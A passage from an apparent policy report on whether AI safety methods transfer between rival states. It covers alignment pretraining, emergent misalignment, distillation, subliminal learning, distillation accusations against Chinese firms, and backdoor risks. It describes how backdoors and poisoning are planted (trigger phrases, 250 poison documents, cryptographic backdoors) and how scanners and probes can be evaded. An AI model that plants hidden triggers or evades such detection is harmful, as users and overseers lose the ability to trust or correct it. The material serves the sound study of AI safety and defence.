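Tice and colleagues wrote artificial documents about situations like those in the article-based questions, but none for the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

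| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good stories helped more than removing the bad ones, and it helped on questions the stories hadn't covered. The effect lasted after all four versions went through the same post-training, which used about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text. In a separate test, the benefit persisted after further training on harmless material.

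However, after post-training, models trained on the good stories scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability. A developer in a close race might not accept that loss, although Tice and colleagues think small changes to the method could reduce it.

There are also reasons to doubt that the benefit would last in a rival's hands. The safety examples in the post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language rather than the behaviour in the test, and post-training that dealt directly with deception might have narrowed the gap between the models. In the test, the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Oddly, after post-training, the model that had read the bad stories behaved better than the one with ordinary text, so researchers don't yet fully understand how pretraining and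 post-training interact.

### Does it hold in larger models?

Tice and colleagues tested no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards (full-size DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion). They cite work suggesting that pretraining has more influence in larger models, which would help a state hoping to pass on safe behaviour.

They also left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers now use to improve models' reasoning. A rival would probably use it, and nobody yet knows whether the good stories would still have an effect after months of such training.

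Research on emergent misalignment is more worrying. In this failure, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Training on code with security flaws can cause it, and a company could easily do that by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. It found the problem in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it consistently, and it was concentrated in the largest ones. With only two clear cases, size may not be the cause. If it is, a rival that builds larger models will find them more prone to this failure.

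The same study found that models usually learn the new task before they misbehave. In one example, a model trained for eight steps learned the task and stayed aligned, while one trained for 40 steps became misaligned. A developer could therefore avoid much of the damage by stopping early, provided it tests for misbehaviour as well as coding skill. Tice and colleagues hoped that their good stories would also protect models from emergent misalignment, but found that they didn't.

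Their results may be more useful for sharing data than for sharing models. Most of the benefit remained when they added the good stories only at the end of pretraining, using about 500 million tokens. After post-training, models trained on the stories throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only at the end. A Chinese developer could add such documents to a base model it already has, so the United States wouldn't need to give it a more capable one.

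## Does safety pass from one model to another through distillation and shared data?

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so a rival can do it without the teacher's weights. Developers often distill their own models because a smaller student is cheaper to run. A student mainly learns the behavior its developer prompts the teacher to produce, and few developers prompt for refusals. A Chinese company that trains on an American model's answers would therefore probably import some of the model's skills but little of its safety training.

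### Probabilities and written answers

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a form of distillation in which the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a user requests an email that will trick an accountant, and the teacher's answer can start with one of only three words. The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95, "Here" 0.04 and "Dear" 0.01. A student that saw only the word "Sorry" would not learn that "Here" was four times as likely as "Dear". Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

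The two small probabilities have little effect on training, so developers usually soften them. A network first gives each token i a raw score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) uses the same three numbers as an example, and a temperature of 3 turns them into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14.

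The student then tries to minimise this loss:

L = (1 − α) × CE + α × T² × KL

CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The developer chooses α to balance the two, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

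The KL divergence is the sum of p_t × ln(p_t/p_s) over all tokens, where p_t is the teacher's softened probability and p_s is the student's. If the student's probabilities start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.12. If training moves them to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, the divergence falls to about 0.003. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher.

An outside company usually can't see all these probabilities. It gets the teacher's written answers and trains the student to make each token in them more likely, as developers do with human answers in the first step of RLHF. A single answer reveals much less than the full probabilities, but the company could estimate them by asking the same question many times, since about 95 answers in 100 would open with "Sorry".

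### Why coding answers contain no refusals

In both forms of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's behaviour on the prompts its developer has collected. Suppose a company collects 100,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary programming questions. The teacher has no reason to refuse these questions, so every example is a request followed by a helpful answer. The data don't show what the teacher would do if someone asked for the fraudulent email. If the student already refused such requests, this training might make it less likely to refuse, since further training on ordinary instructions made other aligned models less safe.

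Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists what three Chinese companies allegedly tried to obtain from Claude. The list does not include refusals of dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, MiniMax sought programming and tool use. Moonshot sought those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek sought reasoning and also had Claude grade answers against rubrics.

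DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks these were meant to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. So distillation can pass on limits when the student model's developer wants them.

Some of Claude's safeguards are also not in its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate classifier that the company runs to block dangerous biology requests. A student model could learn Claude's own refusals but not this classifier, because a blocked request produces no answer to copy.

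Dangerous abilities seem to spread more easily than safety does. Anthropic reports from its own research, without giving figures, that distillation can help a model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the answers it trains on contain little about either subject. This is plausible because better reasoning helps with almost any task, but thousands of good programming answers don't teach a model which requests to decline.

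A developer could use the same process to make a student model safer. It could ask the teacher for the fraudulent email, the same email disguised as a scene in a play, and the harmless sample for staff training. The student's training data would then show which requests the teacher refuses as well as how it refuses them.

Distillation may work especially well for guard classifiers, because all their training examples concern safety. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, distillation can transfer the decision quality of a 70-billion-parameter language model to a student 200 times smaller. A Chinese company could therefore use OpenAI's slow gpt-oss-safeguard to label a large set of requests, check the labels on Chinese text, and then train a small, fast classifier on them.

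### Did DeepSeek's refusals reach its students?

DeepSeek's own distilled models offer a rough test. In *R1dacted*, the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored almost none of the political prompts that R1 censored. But Rager and colleagues found that it refused to discuss some topics that the original Llama would discuss, so some of R1's limits apparently transferred. Perhaps the distilled model refuses only questions very similar to those in its training data.

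Most of the political refusals failed to carry over, even though DeepSeek had full access to its own teacher model and no need to hide what it was doing. An outside company that collects only the answers it finds useful would probably end up with even fewer refusals. However, refusals to help with weapons or fraud may transfer differently from political censorship.

### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

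In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait that doesn't appear in its training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their method:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that loves owls writes "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".
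2. They discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A student model whose teacher favors owls tends to name owls, and it also mentions them in answers to everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in a smaller Qwen model.

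Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for a student and teacher that start with the same weights. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's output on the number task responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the two point in the same direction:

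dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the task.

A toy model with two weights shows how this could make a student prefer owls. Suppose a model's preference for owls, its owl score, is w₁ + 2w₂, and its output on the number task is 3w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by 0.1 and 0.2, which raises both its owl score and its number output by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student changes its weights by 0.15 and 0.05 to move toward the teacher's number output. This raises the student's owl score by 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, half the teacher's gain, although the student was trained on no text about owls.

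Suppose the student started from a different base model, in which the owl score depends on the weights with strengths 1 and −3. The same step would change its owl score by 0.15 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.

The calculation covers one very small step and doesn't show that the effect will be large enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the teacher got its trait from an instruction.

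Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a training method that needs little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank determines how many numbers the method can adjust. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training can change 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher model that favored wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

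| LoRA rank | Tested with the same standing instructions as in training | Tested with no standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, even though teacher and student started from the same model. It also largely disappeared when they changed the standing instructions, only two sentences telling the model that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also depended on LoRA.

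*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found the effect in models that process images as well as text, and found that it grew stronger with more data from the teacher.

Chinese companies with their own base models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are unlikely to pick up Claude's good habits this way. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transfer fell to nearly zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. The effect might matter more for a company that built on Llama and then trained its model on another Llama model's output, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

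Ordinary text may pass more from one model to another than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a later variant in which hidden preferences passed between different families of models, such as Gemma and GPT, through text that didn't obviously mention them. Simple measures of word meaning could identify the topic of the preference, so at least part of the signal was in the text. A teacher's general attitudes might therefore influence a rival's model a little. But these experiments tested fondness for things such as a country or a politician, and don't show that caution about dangerous requests would also pass on.

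### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled American models without permission on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

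The alleged campaigns then grew. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent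 threatened sanctions.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly in AI. It said distillation was common practice, including among American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment.

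The public evidence supports some of the American claims better than others.

| Claim | Public support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale | Detailed accounts from Anthropic and three US agencies, based on account data, internet addresses and reports from other companies | Outsiders can't examine the records, and the accusers are commercial or political rivals |
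| Distillation is the core of these companies' AI development | The agencies infer it from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, according to CNN | How many answers the companies used in training, and how much their models gained |
| The Chinese government knew | The agencies consider it likely, according to The Next Web | What officials knew, and whether they approved |
| Distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards | A general statement by Anthropic, and the way distillation works | How the students' refusals compare with those of similar models trained without Claude's answers |

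In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and in September it wrote more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". Neither statement came with test results. White House official Michael Kratsios also warned that distillation could strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but he meant guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" rather than those that block help with weapons.

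American government tests of Chinese models don't settle whether distillation passes on safety. DeepSeek's weak resistance to jailbreaks fits Anthropic's claim, but the tests can't show whether distillation caused it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although the agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too. Its refusals could have come from Claude's answers or from Z.ai's own safety training. Researchers could find out by comparing two copies of a base model, as for capability spillover, but using safety tests.

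Distillation could also work against safety if developers seeking dangerous skills avoid the teacher models with the most safety to pass on. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's researchers first tried to get cyberattack skill from Fable, a Claude model with strong cyber safeguards. It says that when the safeguards interfered, they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker protections.

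### Does blocking distillation keep safety out too?

Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before an answer. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that distillers value this more than the answers. Software customers receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks whether anyone has changed the conversation, as its *Preserved thinking* describes. If so, the request fails or goes ahead without the old reasoning.

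In October, Anthropic estimated that its new measures had cut the amount of reasoning extracted by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

These measures could also block some useful safety data. Claude's reasoning about a refusal might show why it will write a sample fraudulent email for staff training but not one addressed to a real accountant. A student model could learn more from that reasoning than from a short apology. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese safety team can't openly use it to generate training data or grade another model's answers.

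But the alleged campaigns were probably passing on very little safety, because a company collecting programming skill has more reason to throw refusals away than to keep them. If even one in a thousand of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained a refusal, that would be 151,000 examples, enough for a large safety data set, but only if Alibaba kept them. Blocking the campaigns therefore stops a lot of capability from leaking and probably prevents little safety from spreading.

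One exception is a case in which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, those customers benefited from Claude's refusals until the accounts used to reach Claude were blocked. No government would choose to share safety this way, since the customers didn't know that their private data were going to an American company.

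An American company could instead block distillation and publish safety data separately. It could select dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, then release its model's answers with short explanations. A rival could train on these without getting the model's reasoning about programming or mathematics. The rival's developers would still have to want to use the data.

One of the agencies' recommendations could make this kind of sharing harder. They suggest that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, though they would tell legitimate researchers. The Next Web points out that a company could wrongly suspect an ordinary customer, who would then unknowingly get worse answers. A Chinese developer would also have reason to wonder whether the same company had altered the safety data it was offering for free.

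## Why would a rival suspect sabotage, and could it check?

A developer offered a safety method by a rival state has to consider whether the rival tampered with it. A sabotaged method could leave the developer's AI systems less safe than tests suggest, or give the rival a secret way to control them. Even a sound method won't help if the developer is too suspicious to use it.

### What sabotage could look like

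A state could publish a method with a flaw it knows about but doesn't disclose. The method might train a model to refuse the fraudulent email from the earlier password example in every standard test, but not when the request appears in the middle of a long document. The receiver builds everything itself, so it can find the flaw if it thinks to test for it. Publishing a bad method would also be clumsy sabotage, because the saboteur's own companies and allies read the same papers.

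Altered software can do more damage because it runs on the receiver's computers. A tampered evaluation framework could mark certain failures as passes or, if it has access to the weights of the model it tests, send them to an outside server. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can also hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when the model is loaded. But this is an old problem in computer security, and programmers can read the source code, scan files for malware and run the program on a computer with no network connection.

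Poisoned training data contains examples that someone has added or changed to teach a model something harmful. People can read the data, but perhaps not all of it, and traits can sometimes pass between models through data that looks harmless.

A sabotaged guard classifier could miss certain inputs. For example, it might catch every fraudulent request except those containing a particular odd phrase, which testers would have no reason to try. The receiver can limit the damage by running its own classifier as well and blocking whatever either one flags, so that anything its own classifier would catch is still blocked.

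Of everything a state might share, a finished model is the hardest to inspect, because nobody can read its weights and it can do so many things. It could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, the model might refuse to write a fraudulent email unless the request begins with a secret phrase.

The table ranks the gifts from easiest to hardest to inspect.

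| Gift | Possible sabotage | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a method | A flaw the inventors kept quiet about | Rebuild the method and test it on the receiver's own models |
| Software with source code | Code that leaks weights or falsifies results | Read the code, compile it and run it offline |
| Training data | Examples that teach a hidden behaviour | Read or filter the data, then test a model trained on them |
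| Guard classifier | Blindness to certain inputs | Test it on the receiver's own examples and keep a second classifier |
| Finished model | A backdoor in the weights | Scan the weights and monitor the model in use |

### How little poison it takes

Anyone who can add a small amount of text to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that each contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. For the largest model, the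 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, a state can't make a rival's poisoned data harmless by adding plenty of its own clean data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came after them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked.

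The study has important limits, because gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. When they kept training one set of poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. But they also cite a different technique that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without showing it that prompt, so someone searching the data for the trigger wouldn't find it.

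Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Its researchers trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, such as the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but the models otherwise behaved normally. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and Souly and colleagues add that it was more likely to persist in larger models.

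*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised kind of training that has since removed backdoors better, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. But complete removal is still an unsolved problem, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A receiver can therefore reduce the danger but can't be certain that a model is clean.

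### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by any efficient search, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans.

The company can hide a small extra component in the model. This component reads the least important digits of an application, such as the last few digits of the requested amount, and checks whether they form a valid digital signature for the rest of the application. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, although others can check it. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves normally.

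The bank has almost no chance of discovering this by testing. Suppose that finding a valid signature is as hard as guessing 100 binary digits. A tester who made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about a 0.03% chance of success. Copying another customer's signature wouldn't help, because each signature fits only one application.

This trick works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model and not inspect it. An expert who examined the model's inner workings might notice the component that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with the weights and all the training data can't efficiently detect a backdoor. The saboteur uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. This proof doesn't cover large language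 models, but it shows that full access to the weights doesn't guarantee that an inspector can find a backdoor.

The receiver is in a better position if it trains the model itself and the rival supplies only data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. Every backdoor has a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model this rule, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker can't use a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the backdoor works on 95% of triggers and goes off by mistake on 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

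However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have none until someone uses the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, control the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret. Kaneko gives a worried state some reason to ask for data rather than a finished model, but the data could still be unsafe.

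### What the two governments suspect

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip the American company made for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier.

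The regulator's statement, which TRT World quotes, cites American lawmakers who had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It doesn't describe any test that found a backdoor. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, so at that stage the regulator was only demanding an explanation.

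Texas, New York and several other US states banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, as did parts of the federal government. Officials worried mainly about surveillance, censorship and the user data that DeepSeek's app sends to China. A backdoor in the weights is a different danger, because it would also affect people who downloaded the model and ran it offline.

### Did DeepSeek sabotage its code?

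*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025 by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports behaviour in the full DeepSeek-R1 model that looked more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions, most of which added an irrelevant detail about the customer. One version told the model it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, making 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 answers and found that the scoring model was 91% accurate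 at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added detail, and 27.2% of the time when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code also became less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a detailed answer in its reasoning.

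In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a web app for Uyghurs, and every attempt had severe security flaws. R1's mistakes were less serious when the app was for a football fan club.

CrowdStrike summarises the main result as an increase of "up to 50%". The rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, of which about 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet version and 48 with the baseline. With 120 versions to compare with the baseline, chance could easily produce one or two differences that large, but it is a less convincing explanation for the similar results with several politically sensitive names. CrowdStrike gives no figures for how much the same names affected Western models' code, which would have been a useful comparison.

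The test doesn't show that DeepSeek intended any of this, and CrowdStrike thinks the company probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese government's political rules, and R1 may then have learned to associate these names with bad things in general, including bad code. VentureBeat went much further and wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance".

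R1's behaviour also doesn't look much like competent sabotage. A deliberately planted backdoor often works nearly every time, but most of R1's code for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw. A saboteur would also want to avoid attention, but R1 openly refused many requests and, in one of CrowdStrike's examples, wrote code that didn't run. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses like this by accident, because they learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. The researchers call these weaknesses natural trojans.

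Proving intent would require other evidence, such as training examples that paired these names with insecure code, or messages between DeepSeek's staff. A programmer working for a Tibetan organisation has good reason to avoid R1 whatever the cause of the insecure code.

### Ways to check a tool from a rival

The receiver's most reliable check is to read the paper and rebuild the method from scratch. This keeps the giver's code, data and weights, and anything hidden in them, out of the receiver's systems. Rebuilding takes researchers and computing power, both of which may be scarce, and it won't reveal a flaw in the idea itself. The receiver can run its own tests for such flaws and ask whether the giver's companies use the method on their own models.

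If the source code of shared software is public, many people can check it for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues worry about "verification backdoors", which would let a state pretend to comply with an agreement while breaking it. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and offering large bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. Bounties give outsiders a reason to look, but someone who finds a serious flaw may be able to sell it to an intelligence service for more money. A deliberate flaw can also look just like an honest mistake.

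Software often arrives already compiled, or translated into instructions that people can hardly read. A rival could inspect the public source code and still not know whether the compiled program came from it. A reproducible build lets the rival check, because everyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. American and Chinese engineers could each compile an evaluation framework and compare the files. If the files matched, the engineers would know that nobody had slipped something into the compiled version.

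Doing the same for a trained model is much harder. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In a common number format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips working in parallel may not always add numbers in the same order, and small differences can grow during training. Two training runs can therefore produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Retraining a large model also costs about as much as training it the first time.

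A state that repeats the training and gets an identical model might still miss sabotage, because training with the saboteur's random numbers reproduces any backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention one remedy, which is for several parties to generate the random numbers together. For example, each state could choose a secret number and send the other a scrambled version that fixes its choice without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum. Neither state can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

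Two states could also develop a tool jointly. The receiver's engineers would then understand how it works and could object to anything suspicious. To stop either side from using its access to plant a backdoor, the states could require engineers from both sides to approve every change, and each state could compile its own copy.

### Scanning a finished model

A state that receives only a finished model can't rebuild it, so it has to search the weights for a backdoor. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. A backdoored model tends to memorise some of the examples used to poison it, so the scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat format, which can make it repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious phrases and looks for signs of a backdoor, such as unusually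 predictable answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested.

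The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, and one that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The detection rate is a bigger problem, because a hostile giver with the same scanner could test its model first and hand over only a version that passes. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that a model it is given contains a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors, a clean result would ordinarily lower that chance to about 0.6%, but it would stay at about 5% if a hostile giver would have screened the model first.

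The scanner's approach may also miss backdoors that respond to a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from and measures how strongly the changes affect each token. It then looks for a token that stands out compared with several clean models built from the same original. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In two families of small models, it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

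Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method, and the method failed on all of them. Their backdoors still worked, and they answered ordinary questions as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original for comparison. A state that trusted Meta's original Llama model could use the method on a version that a rival had retrained, but not on a model that the rival had built from scratch.

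Larger models are also harder to check. Khilar cites a study of detectors for poisoned LoRA corrections, which are small sets of extra weights. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the detectors separated poisoned corrections from clean ones perfectly. At 7 billion parameters, they ranked a poisoned correction as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Microsoft tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-R1's size.

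The receiver can also monitor the model while people use it. Reese and colleagues describe simple probes that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a backdoor is active. On average, the best probe for each backdoor ranked a case with an active backdoor above one without 93.5% of the time. The probes did better when the bad output came straight after the trigger (99.8%) than when it could appear anywhere later in the text (86.5%). However, the researchers trained the probes using triggers they already knew. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions probes that scored above 99% on models like those in *Sleeper Agents* without any examples of the trigger, but those were also controlled experiments.

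### When suspicion is a pretext

A government has good reason to suspect sabotage if its rival could have tampered with a gift, would gain from doing so, and could expect to escape both detection and harm to itself. A finished model that a rival supplies privately for use in the power grid is a clear example. Inspect, the British evaluation framework, is much less likely to be sabotaged, because anyone can read its source code and the British and American governments use it themselves.

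Officials may still call such a tool a security risk because they don't want to test their models, or because they want to protect domestic companies. If they are offered the chance to have engineers read the code, compile it and run it offline, and they still refuse the tool without naming a remaining danger, security is probably not their real objection. The same is true if they ban a foreign model for a flaw that they accept in domestic ones.

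China's questions to Nvidia were partly reasonable, because a buyer can't easily inspect the inside of an advanced chip and American lawmakers had called for tracking. But the regulator presented no technical evidence, and China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The American bans on DeepSeek make sense if the aim is to stop officials from sending government data to a company in China. A ban on a downloaded copy that researchers test on an isolated computer would be harder to justify. An official who cited CrowdStrike's results as proof of Chinese sabotage would be claiming more than CrowdStrike does.

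The American agencies' advice to alter answers to suspected distillers gives a rival another reason to suspect sabotage. The United States could make a gift of safety data easier to trust by publishing the data and having American companies train on the same files, because any poison would then end up in American models too.

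## Does safety training done in English work in other languages and cultures?

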